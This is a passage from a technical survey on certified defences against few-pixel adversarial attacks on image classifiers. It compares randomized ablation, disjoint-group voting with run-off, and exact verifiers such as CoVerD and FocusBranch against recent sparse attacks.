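The attack also gives some idea of how a real base classifier handles altered pixels. When 31 pixels have changed, Δ is 0.846, so about 85% of the copies show at least one of them. If the base classifier had voted as the attacker wanted on every such copy, 12 altered pixels would have been enough to defeat even a unanimous vote. The correct label of a typical image starts with about 90% of the votes at this k, and the classifier abstains when the label loses its lead, at around half. The attack therefore changed about 40 percentage points of the vote, or roughly half the votes from copies that showed an altered pixel. This estimate is rough because it combines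 medians from different sets of images.

### What the attack left untried

The median of 31 pixels comes from one attack, which is poorly suited to a voting classifier. Each of the 31 pixels moved the vote by about 1.3 points on average, while the sampling error of a vote over 10,000 copies is about half a point. A search based only on the final label can't distinguish useful pixels from useless ones until the vote is close to a tie.

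A gradient attack would get more information from each query. Levine and Feizi did not use one because the smoothed classifier counts labels, and a count doesn't change smoothly with the pixel values. Salman and colleagues had already found a way around this for Gaussian smoothing by averaging the base classifier's output probabilities over many noisy copies and following the gradient of the average. The same method should work for ablation, since each copy provides a gradient for its k visible pixels and together the copies cover the image. Levine and Feizi thought the adaptation would differ too much from Carlini and Wagner's standard gradient attack, which minimizes the number of changed pixels, to allow a direct comparison with other defences, but this doesn't make the adapted attack any weaker.

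They compared the Pointwise attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack on plain MNIST networks. The Pointwise attack needed a median of 9 pixels and the Carlini–Wagner attack a mean of 8.5, so they judged the two comparably effective. These networks were undefended, so their labels respond directly to each pixel, without sampling noise.

The sample is also small, at 275 images, so a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 44th to the 56th percentile of the measured values. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 8 and 31, but the missing gradient attack could explain a good part of it.

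### Every change of one or two pixels

Lee and colleagues measured the gap between certified and true robustness for random pixel replacement with κ = 0.8 on black-and-white MNIST by searching every possible change to one or two pixels. Each pixel has only one other value, so there are 784 ways to change one pixel and 306,936 ways to change two.

| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy after exhaustive search (%) | Gap (points) |
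|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 | 95.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 92.6 | 15.2 |

Lee and colleagues call the certificate reasonably tight at one pixel and too pessimistic at two. Among the 10,000 test images, it fails to certify about 330 robust images at one pixel and about 1,520 at two.

Running the network on 100,000 copies of each altered image would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ runs per test image, and Lee and colleagues do not describe how they estimated so many vote shares. Every copy of an altered image is also a possible copy of the original, so one can label copies of the original once and then, for each altered image, reweight the votes by how much more or less likely each copy is under that image. Whatever method they used, the two accuracies in the search column contain some sampling error.

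A search over three pixels would cover 80 million combinations, and a search over eight pixels would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸. Grey images are much harder to search because each pixel has 255 other values, which gives about 20 billion ways to change just two pixels. Levine and Feizi ran no exhaustive search on their ablation classifier, so its true robust accuracy is unknown even at one pixel.

### Why the gap widens with each pixel

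When an attacker can change two pixels instead of one, certified accuracy falls by 14.7 points and true accuracy by 2.8. If an image's correct label has 96% of the votes, the certificate guarantees that label at least 84% after one flipped pixel but only 36% after two.

For the share to fall that far, the base classifier would have to be wrong on exactly the copies in which the noise flips two particular pixels together, and right on all others. With κ = 0.8, these are 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the copies. When the attacker flips the same two pixels, copies with both pixels flipped make up 64% of the total, and the label loses. One changed pixel does less damage because the noise flips any given pixel in 20% of the copies, and the classifier is wrong on only 4%.

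A trained network is unlikely to make its mistakes in this pattern, because it uses the whole image. The noise flips an average of 156.8 of the 784 pixels in each copy, and an attack on two pixels raises the average number of wrong pixels only to 158.0. The network has learned to read digits with that much noise, so its vote share should change little.

The proof for randomized ablation counts every ablated copy that shows a changed pixel as misclassified, but a real network misclassifies only some of them. This difference grows with the number of changed pixels r, because each additional one affects more copies. Above the largest r that the method can certify, the classifier may still be robust.

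The exact calculation on the Bace molecules showed that smoothed decision trees, too, were much more robust than the general bound could prove. On the same data, changing a single feature was always enough to reverse an unsmoothed tree's answer, while the smoothed tree was consistently more robust.

### Comparisons with unprotected networks

Levine and Feizi also argue that their certificate is tight by comparing it with the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, their certified median is 8 pixels, close to the 8.5 pixels that the attack needs on average against an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, the certified median is 7 pixels and the attack's mean is 5.9.

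This comparison does not show how tight the certificate is, because the two numbers describe different classifiers. Tightness has to be judged against the true robustness of the same smoothed classifier, and the only evidence on that is the attack that reached 31. The comparison also sets a median against a mean, and the attack figures are only upper limits. Yan and Lau report that on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the older ensemble of attacks left only 20.6% of 1,000 test images correctly classified after three changed pixels. A typical image therefore needs at most three changed pixels to be misclassified by that network, but this does not affect how tight the certified median of 7 is.

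However, one classifier is shown to be more robust than another if the lower limit on its robustness exceeds the upper limit on the other's. On MNIST, the certified median of 8 pixels exceeds the 4 pixels that defeat the network trained against small changes to all pixels. On CIFAR-10, changing ten pixels reduces a standard network's accuracy to 0.1%, while Hammoudeh and Lowd used ablation at k = 15 to certify at least half of the test images against ten changed pixels, though this considerably lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

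### Stronger attacks since 2024

Sparse attacks have improved greatly since the Pointwise attack. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes a gradient attack that keeps a new colour and a score for every pixel. At each step it applies the new colours to the allowed number of pixels with the highest scores, and uses the gradient of the network's error to adjust both colours and scores. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps without success, it draws new scores at random. The paper's combined test, sparse-AutoAttack, runs two versions of this attack and then a random search, with up to 10,000 steps each. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds.

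The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of seven of their 15 CIFAR-10 networks when an attacker may change 20 pixels. PGD₀ is an older gradient attack from 2019. For each of the first three kinds of training, the table lists the network that did best under sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD₀ | Under sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against small changes to all pixels | 84.6 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
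| Against changes of limited Euclidean length | 91.8 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| Against a limited sum of absolute changes | 80.7 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Against PGD₀, with the TRADES method | 90.0 | 61.1 | 4.5 |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, with the TRADES method | 89.8 | 86.1 | 61.7 |
| None | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The network trained against PGD₀ was 61.1% robust under that attack but 4.5% robust under the newer ones. The median of 31 for ablation comes from a single attack from the same year as PGD₀, so it could also be much lower under a better attack.

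The 2026 attack by Yan and Lau searches by swapping pixels. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to add and drop, and to set each added pixel to an extreme colour. It keeps a swap only if the swap moves the network closer to an error. This rule matters most, because without it the share of CIFAR-10 images left unbroken rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, the gradient ranked candidate pixels worse than chance, which explains why attacks that only follow the gradient do badly there.

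Yan and Lau compared their attack with sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings. Their attack was significantly stronger in eight and no more than one point weaker in 17, with less than half the computation. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, their attack lowered accuracy at 20 changed pixels from 61.3% to 58.0% on 2,000 test images, and all the attacks together lowered it to 56.3%. On ImageNet, the most robust of five networks kept 23.4% accuracy against all the attacks at 50 changed pixels and 11.7% at 100.

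These upper limits on robust accuracy can be compared with ablation's lower limits. At k = 7, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 35.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 26 changed pixels, and so at least as many against 20. The network trained against Sparse-PGD without TRADES has a robust accuracy of at most about 31.9% at 20 pixels, so ablation is probably more robust there, although it classifies only 57.8% of unaltered images correctly. The TRADES network's robust accuracy could be anything up to 56.3%, so we don't yet know whether it is more or less robust than ablation. On ImageNet, ablation at k = 500 certified about a quarter of 400 images against 63 pixels, close to the 23.4% that the best network kept under attack at 50 pixels. The samples are too small for a difference of two points to show which is more robust.

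### No recent attack on an ablated vote

None of the 18 settings in Yan and Lau's comparison or the 15 CIFAR-10 networks in Zhong and Liu's main comparison involves a smoothed classifier. Yan and Lau cite ablation only as an example of a defence that gives a lower bound on robustness. Nobody appears to have published tests of any of these newer attacks against an ablation-smoothed classifier.

Computation is one obstacle. An attacker who averaged the base classifier's outputs over 1,000 copies at each of 10,000 steps would need a forward pass and a backward pass for every copy at every step. Yan and Lau count a backward pass as two forward passes, so the attack would require as much computation as 30 million forward passes per image. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 on a single 2019 graphics card, this would take about 75 minutes per image, or 52 days for 1,000 images.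 Several modern cards would make it feasible.

A swap could also seem to improve the attack by chance, because votes over different random copies vary. To avoid this, the attacker could use the same 1,000 sets of visible pixels before and after each swap. The outputs for copies that show none of the swapped pixels would then stay the same, so any change in the vote would come from the swap. A final check would need new random copies, since the search might have found an image that fools the classifier only on those 1,000.

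## Deterministic certificates for the same attacks

Some certificates against pixel-count attacks use no random copies, so they have no failure probability α. Feature partition aggregation, which Hammoudeh and Lowd developed and compared with ablation, divides the pixels into fixed groups and counts the votes exactly. Verifiers such as CoVerD and FocusBranch prove that no change to r pixels of a given image alters the label an ordinary network gives it.

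### One small network for each group of pixels

Feature partition aggregation divides the d pixels into T groups that do not overlap. (Here T is a number; in the ablation proof it was the random set of positions.) It trains a separate small network on each group, and each network sees the same positions in every image. Each network votes for one label, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in the dataset's list of classes.

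Every pixel belongs to exactly one group, so changing one pixel affects the input of only one network. An attacker who changes r pixels can therefore change at most r votes. Each changed vote can move from the leading label to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The certified radius is half the lead, rounded down. If the rival would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving.

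Suppose T = 25 on CIFAR-10, so that each network sees about 41 pixels. Twelve networks vote "cat", eight vote "dog", and the other five votes go to five different labels. The lead is four votes, so the radius is 2. After two pixels change, "cat" and "dog" have ten votes each at worst, and "cat" wins the tie because it precedes "dog" in the list of labels. A third changed pixel could make it eleven to nine for "dog". If all 25 networks had voted "cat", the radius would be 12.

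The certificate needs T network runs per image, while ablation needs thousands to estimate its vote shares. The classifier also never abstains, and it always returns the same label for the same image, so the certificate applies directly to the label it returns for the altered image.

The guarantee extends to attacks on the training data, which ablation does not cover. An attacker who changes the same r positions in every training image and in the test image affects at most r of the networks. For 41.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified the label against changes at any 25 positions, which allows up to 1.25 million altered pixels across the 50,000 training images. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

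### A run-off between the two leading labels

In the example, the five votes for other labels do not count towards "cat", even if most of those networks score "cat" above "dog". A run-off vote, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2023 for defences against tampered training data, uses these scores. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

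Suppose four of the five remaining networks prefer "cat" to "dog". "Cat" then wins the second round by 16 votes to 9. An attacker has two ways to change the result:

- Make a rival win the second round. For "dog" this takes four changed votes, because three still leave "cat" ahead by 13 to 12. Any other label would first have to push "dog" out of the top two, which also takes at least four changes, since "dog" has eight votes and the others have at most one.
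- Keep "cat" out of the second round. Two labels would have to overtake it in the first round. Moving six votes from "cat" to "bird" would achieve this, leaving "dog" with eight, "bird" with seven and "cat" with six, but five would not be enough.

An attack must change at least four pixels to succeed, so the radius is 3 instead of 2. The networks are the same, and only the counting differs. With two classes there are no votes for other labels, so the run-off gives the same result as the ordinary vote.

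### Larger radii than ablation, and faster certificates

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared this method with their rerun of ablation, which used smaller values of k and the runner-up condition. For each method, the table gives the settings with the largest median certified radius.

| Dataset | Method | Median certified radius | Accuracy (%) | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, k = 15 | 10 | 64.7 | 5.4 s |
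| CIFAR-10 | Disjoint groups with run-off, T = 115 | 13 | 62.4 | 0.0073 s |
| MNIST | Ablation, k = 25 | 10 | 93.1 | 0.68 s |
| MNIST | Disjoint groups with run-off, T = 60 | 12 | 87.2 | 0.0029 s |

The larger radius lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 points on MNIST. At the same median radius of 10 pixels, disjoint groups are more accurate than ablation on both datasets, with 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% against 93.1% on MNIST.

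Disjoint groups still certify more images than ablation at larger radii. With T = 180, they certified 41.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 24 changed pixels, compared with 37.3% for ablation.

Certification was 743 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 235 times faster on MNIST. Training took about ten times as long at these values of T, because the method trains 115 or 60 networks instead of one. With T = 25, training took only twice as long on CIFAR-10 and four times as long on MNIST. The networks are small, and the CIFAR-10 ones follow ResNet9, which trains in as little as a minute. They are also independent, so several graphics cards can share the work.

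Any type of model can serve as a voter, which helps with tables of mixed data. Hammoudeh and Lowd used gradient-boosted decision trees and reached a median radius of four features when predicting temperatures and three when predicting house prices, compared with one for ablation with linear models. Even with linear models as voters, disjoint groups had larger median radii and better accuracy than ablation.

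Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet. They note that other certified defences against tampered training data also avoid the full ImageNet dataset because training takes so much computation. Giving each network as many pixels as ablation does at k = 1,000 would require training 50 ImageNet networks.

### Why a lower ceiling matters little

If each network sees k pixels, there are T = d/k networks. A unanimous vote certifies about T/2 changed pixels, so the largest certifiable radius is about 0.5 · d/k, compared with about 0.69 · d/k for ablation. On CIFAR-10 with 41 visible pixels, the largest radius is 12 for the vote and 16 for ablation.

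Ablation has the higher ceiling because several changed pixels sometimes fall in the same copy. With fixed groups, an attacker can change pixels in r different groups and expose r · k/d of the votes, which is more than ablation's Δ whenever r is greater than 1.

This difference is large only when many copies are exposed. At T = 115, certifying 13 pixels requires a lead of 22.6% of the votes. Ablation with nine visible pixels, about the same number, would require 21.8%, so its higher ceiling would reduce the required lead by less than one percentage point. The difference would be larger on ImageNet, where certifying 16 pixels requires a lead of 64% with 50 groups and 55% with ablation at k = 1,000.

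The run-off explains a good part of the advantage of disjoint groups. With the ordinary vote, their median radius is 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, compared with 10 for ablation on both. At 24 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, disjoint groups with the ordinary vote certified 38.5% of the images, 1.2 points more than ablation, and the run-off added another 3.1 points. Ablation could probably use a run-off too, because an attacker who changes r pixels can change at most a fraction Δ of the votes in either round. The published comparison therefore mixes the effect of the groups with the effect of the voting rule.

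Giving each network evenly spaced pixels also improves certified accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and give each network every T-th one. With T = 115 on CIFAR-10, a typical network gets nine pixels, three or four rows apart and scattered across the columns. A random choice leaves some pixels next to each other, with almost the same information, and leaves large areas empty. Even spacing raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST, compared with random groups of the same size. How well the pixels are spread depends on T, however. With T = 32, every CIFAR-10 network would get a single column of the image. On tabular data, where neighbouring features have no special relation, even spacing had no consistent advantage.

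Ablation can't adopt this spacing without losing its higher ceiling, which comes from drawing from all possible sets of k pixels, most of them unevenly spread. If it drew only from evenly spaced, non-overlapping sets, its exposure probability would rise to r · k/d, the same as for fixed groups. Groups that partly overlap are a compromise, but finding the exact radius for them is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, overlapping groups were sometimes slightly better than random disjoint ones but often worse than evenly spaced ones.

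Each network also has an easier task than ablation's base classifier because it always sees the same positions. This probably improves the votes, but the published results do not separate its effect from the effects of the spacing and the different network designs.

The main benefits of exact counting are speed and certainty. Removing sampling error matters less for the radius. Suppose an image's correct label gets 55% of ablation's votes at k = 15 and its strongest rival gets 26%. With 100,000 copies and the rerun's value of α, sampling lowers the provable lead by about 1.3 points. Certifying one more pixel would require about 2.5 points, so sampling usually reduces ablation's radius by at most one pixel here.

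### Proving robustness without changing the classifier

Ablation and disjoint groups both replace the classifier with a vote. A verifier instead checks an ordinary, unmodified network on each image separately. It must prove, for every set of r pixels, that changing their values cannot change the label. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, so checking them one at a time is infeasible.

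The standard tool for a single check is linear bound propagation. Given the pixels that may vary, it bounds each step of the network's calculation above and below by linear functions. It then uses these functions to derive a lower bound on the difference between the predicted label's score and each other label's score. If all these lower bounds are positive, no values of those pixels can change the label. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose.

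This check often succeeds even when many more than r pixels may vary at once. If an image is safe when 34 particular pixels vary freely, it is also safe against every change to four of those 34, which settles 46,376 sets with a single check. The verifier therefore needs a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of r pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. For example, an image of seven pixels has 21 pairs, and these seven blocks cover them all:

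{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7}.

Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, was the first verifier to use this idea for pixel-count attacks. It checks each block with linear bounds. If a check fails, it splits the block into smaller blocks that together cover every set of r pixels in the original. When a block has only r pixels left and still fails, an exact but much slower solver either finds a successful attack on those pixels or proves that none exists. Calzone therefore always reaches an answer given enough time, but it often failed to finish within five hours when r was 5.

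### Fewer blocks with CoVerD

The running time depends largely on the number of blocks, and for r = 5 on MNIST, Calzone's coverings had on average 8.4 times as many blocks as the best known lower bound for blocks of equal size. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, reduced this number by using coverings from projective geometry, the smallest of which is the seven-block example above. These coverings use very few blocks but exist only for certain numbers of points, and none is useful for exactly the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Their verifier, CoVerD, therefore starts from a covering of more than 784 points, chooses 784 of them at random and deletes the others from every block.

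If we keep only points 1 to 4 of the example, the seven blocks become {1,2,4}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4}, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. Every pair of the remaining points is still in a block. The blocks now have different sizes, which a verifier can easily handle.

One run on an MNIST image, with r = 4 and a six-layer fully connected network, shows how CoVerD chooses a covering. A covering with 137,561 blocks of about 41 pixels needed the fewest checks at the start, but only 66% of blocks of that size passed in a trial. Another covering had 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels, and 94% of blocks of that size passed. CoVerD predicted 28 minutes for the larger blocks and 21 for the smaller ones, so it chose the smaller ones and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards. It ran 659,326 checks instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and none needed the exact solver.

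On average, CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some images robust to six changed pixels, taking up to 42 minutes each.

### Counting only r changes in each block

CoVerD's linear bounds allow all the pixels in a block to change at once, although the attacker can change only r of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes this excess.

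Take a neuron that computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, where each input can range from −1 to 1 and the image has the values (−0.3, 0, 0.65). The neuron's value on the unaltered image is 3.95. Changing the first input can lower it by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. If all three could change, the lower limit would be 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12. If the attacker can change only two, the two largest reductions give −10.6. The new bound adds up only the r largest effects at every neuron. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's small example network, this turns an inconclusive check into a proof.

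They also proved that this bound is the best possible for a linear function. The images that differ from the original in at most r pixels do not form a convex set, since a mixture of two such images can differ from it in more than r pixels. Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all, is the overlap of the box of all valid images and the set of images whose total change is at most r. Moving a pixel all the way to black or white counts as a change of 1. A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the original set, so using the hull does not loosen the bound.

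Leaving out the box makes the bound much worse, even though the hull fills almost all of the other shape in high dimensions. In the example, the attacker could then use the whole budget to move the third input beyond its valid range, and the bound would fall to 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

A single bound over the whole image is still too loose for most networks. With r = 1, it certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had found robust on the fully connected MNIST network. Four convolutional MNIST networks each had more than 90 robust images, of which it certified between 0 and 57. It certified none on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (grayscale clothing images in MNIST's format). The bound works much better within the blocks of a covering, where it made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

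### Fixing changed pixels one at a time

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier of the same name that divides the problem in another way. It can start by computing one bound over all changes to r pixels. If that bound fails, it computes a separate bound for each pixel, covering the changes that include that pixel. Each of these bounds combines the pixel's effect with the r − 1 largest effects of the others. For a background pixel in the corner of a digit image, the effect is usually small, so the check is likely to succeed.

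Each successful check rules out every attack that includes the fixed pixel. Suppose r = 5 and the check succeeds for 700 of the 784 MNIST pixels. Any successful attack must then use only the other 84, which leaves 31 million of the 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The verifier next fixes pairs among those 84 pixels, which takes at most 3,486 checks, then larger sets in the same way.

FocusBranch can also use covering designs, and it runs a small sample of checks on each image to predict which approach will be faster. On one fully connected network with r = 5, it proved 61 of 70 images robust, compared with 49 for fixing pixels alone and 56 for covering designs alone.

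Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, mostly on 100 images each, with a limit of 30 minutes per image on a server with four graphics cards. They first searched for successful attacks, then ran the verifier only on correctly classified images with no known successful attack. With r = 5, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 such images robust. CoVerD proved 375 with the convex-hull bound and 100 without it. The table gives results for six of the networks, with the average time for the images that FocusBranch proved robust.

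| Network | Neurons | Proved, 3 changed pixels | Time | Proved, 6 changed pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained against pixel changes | 384 | 89 of 89 | under 0.1 s | 49 of 61 | 54 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 91 of 91 | 4.7 s | 13 of 59 | 401 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 84 of 84 | 8.7 s | 55 of 62 | 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 68 of 68 | 16.6 s | 4 of 47 | 602 s |
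| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 4 of 5 | 302 s | not run | |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 8 of 9 | 793 s | not run | |

For the last two networks, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images each and stopped at three-pixel attacks, because the bounds were already so loose that the exact solver had to do much of the verification. They set a limit of one hour per image for the largest network.

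### Exact answers for small networks

When a verifier finishes, it determines whether any change to the allowed number of pixels can alter the prediction, which attacks and ablation certificates can leave undecided. On the MNIST network with 3,604 neurons, 84 of the 100 test images withstand every change to three pixels. This count is exact because the network either misclassifies each of the other 16 or has a known attack on it. With six pixels, the number is between 55 and 62. No comparable figures exist for an ablation classifier on grey or colour images. Prediction also takes little compute, since the network runs once per image.

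However, a verifier cannot make a fragile network robust. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, exact verification showed that 61 of the first 100 test images withstand any change to one pixel. Ablation certified 74.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images against a one-pixel change, which is more than any verifier could certify for this network. On MNIST, ablation certified 62.4% of the test images against eight changed pixels, while none of the 13 networks reached that share even at six.

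Verifiers also handle far smaller networks than ablation does. The largest network in Deng and colleagues' tests has 34,688 neurons, while ResNet18 in its usual CIFAR-10 form has about 557,000 and ResNet50 has more than nine million on a 224-by-224 image. A verifier has to bound every neuron, and the errors in these bounds accumulate from layer to layer, whereas ablation's certificate does not loosen as the network grows.
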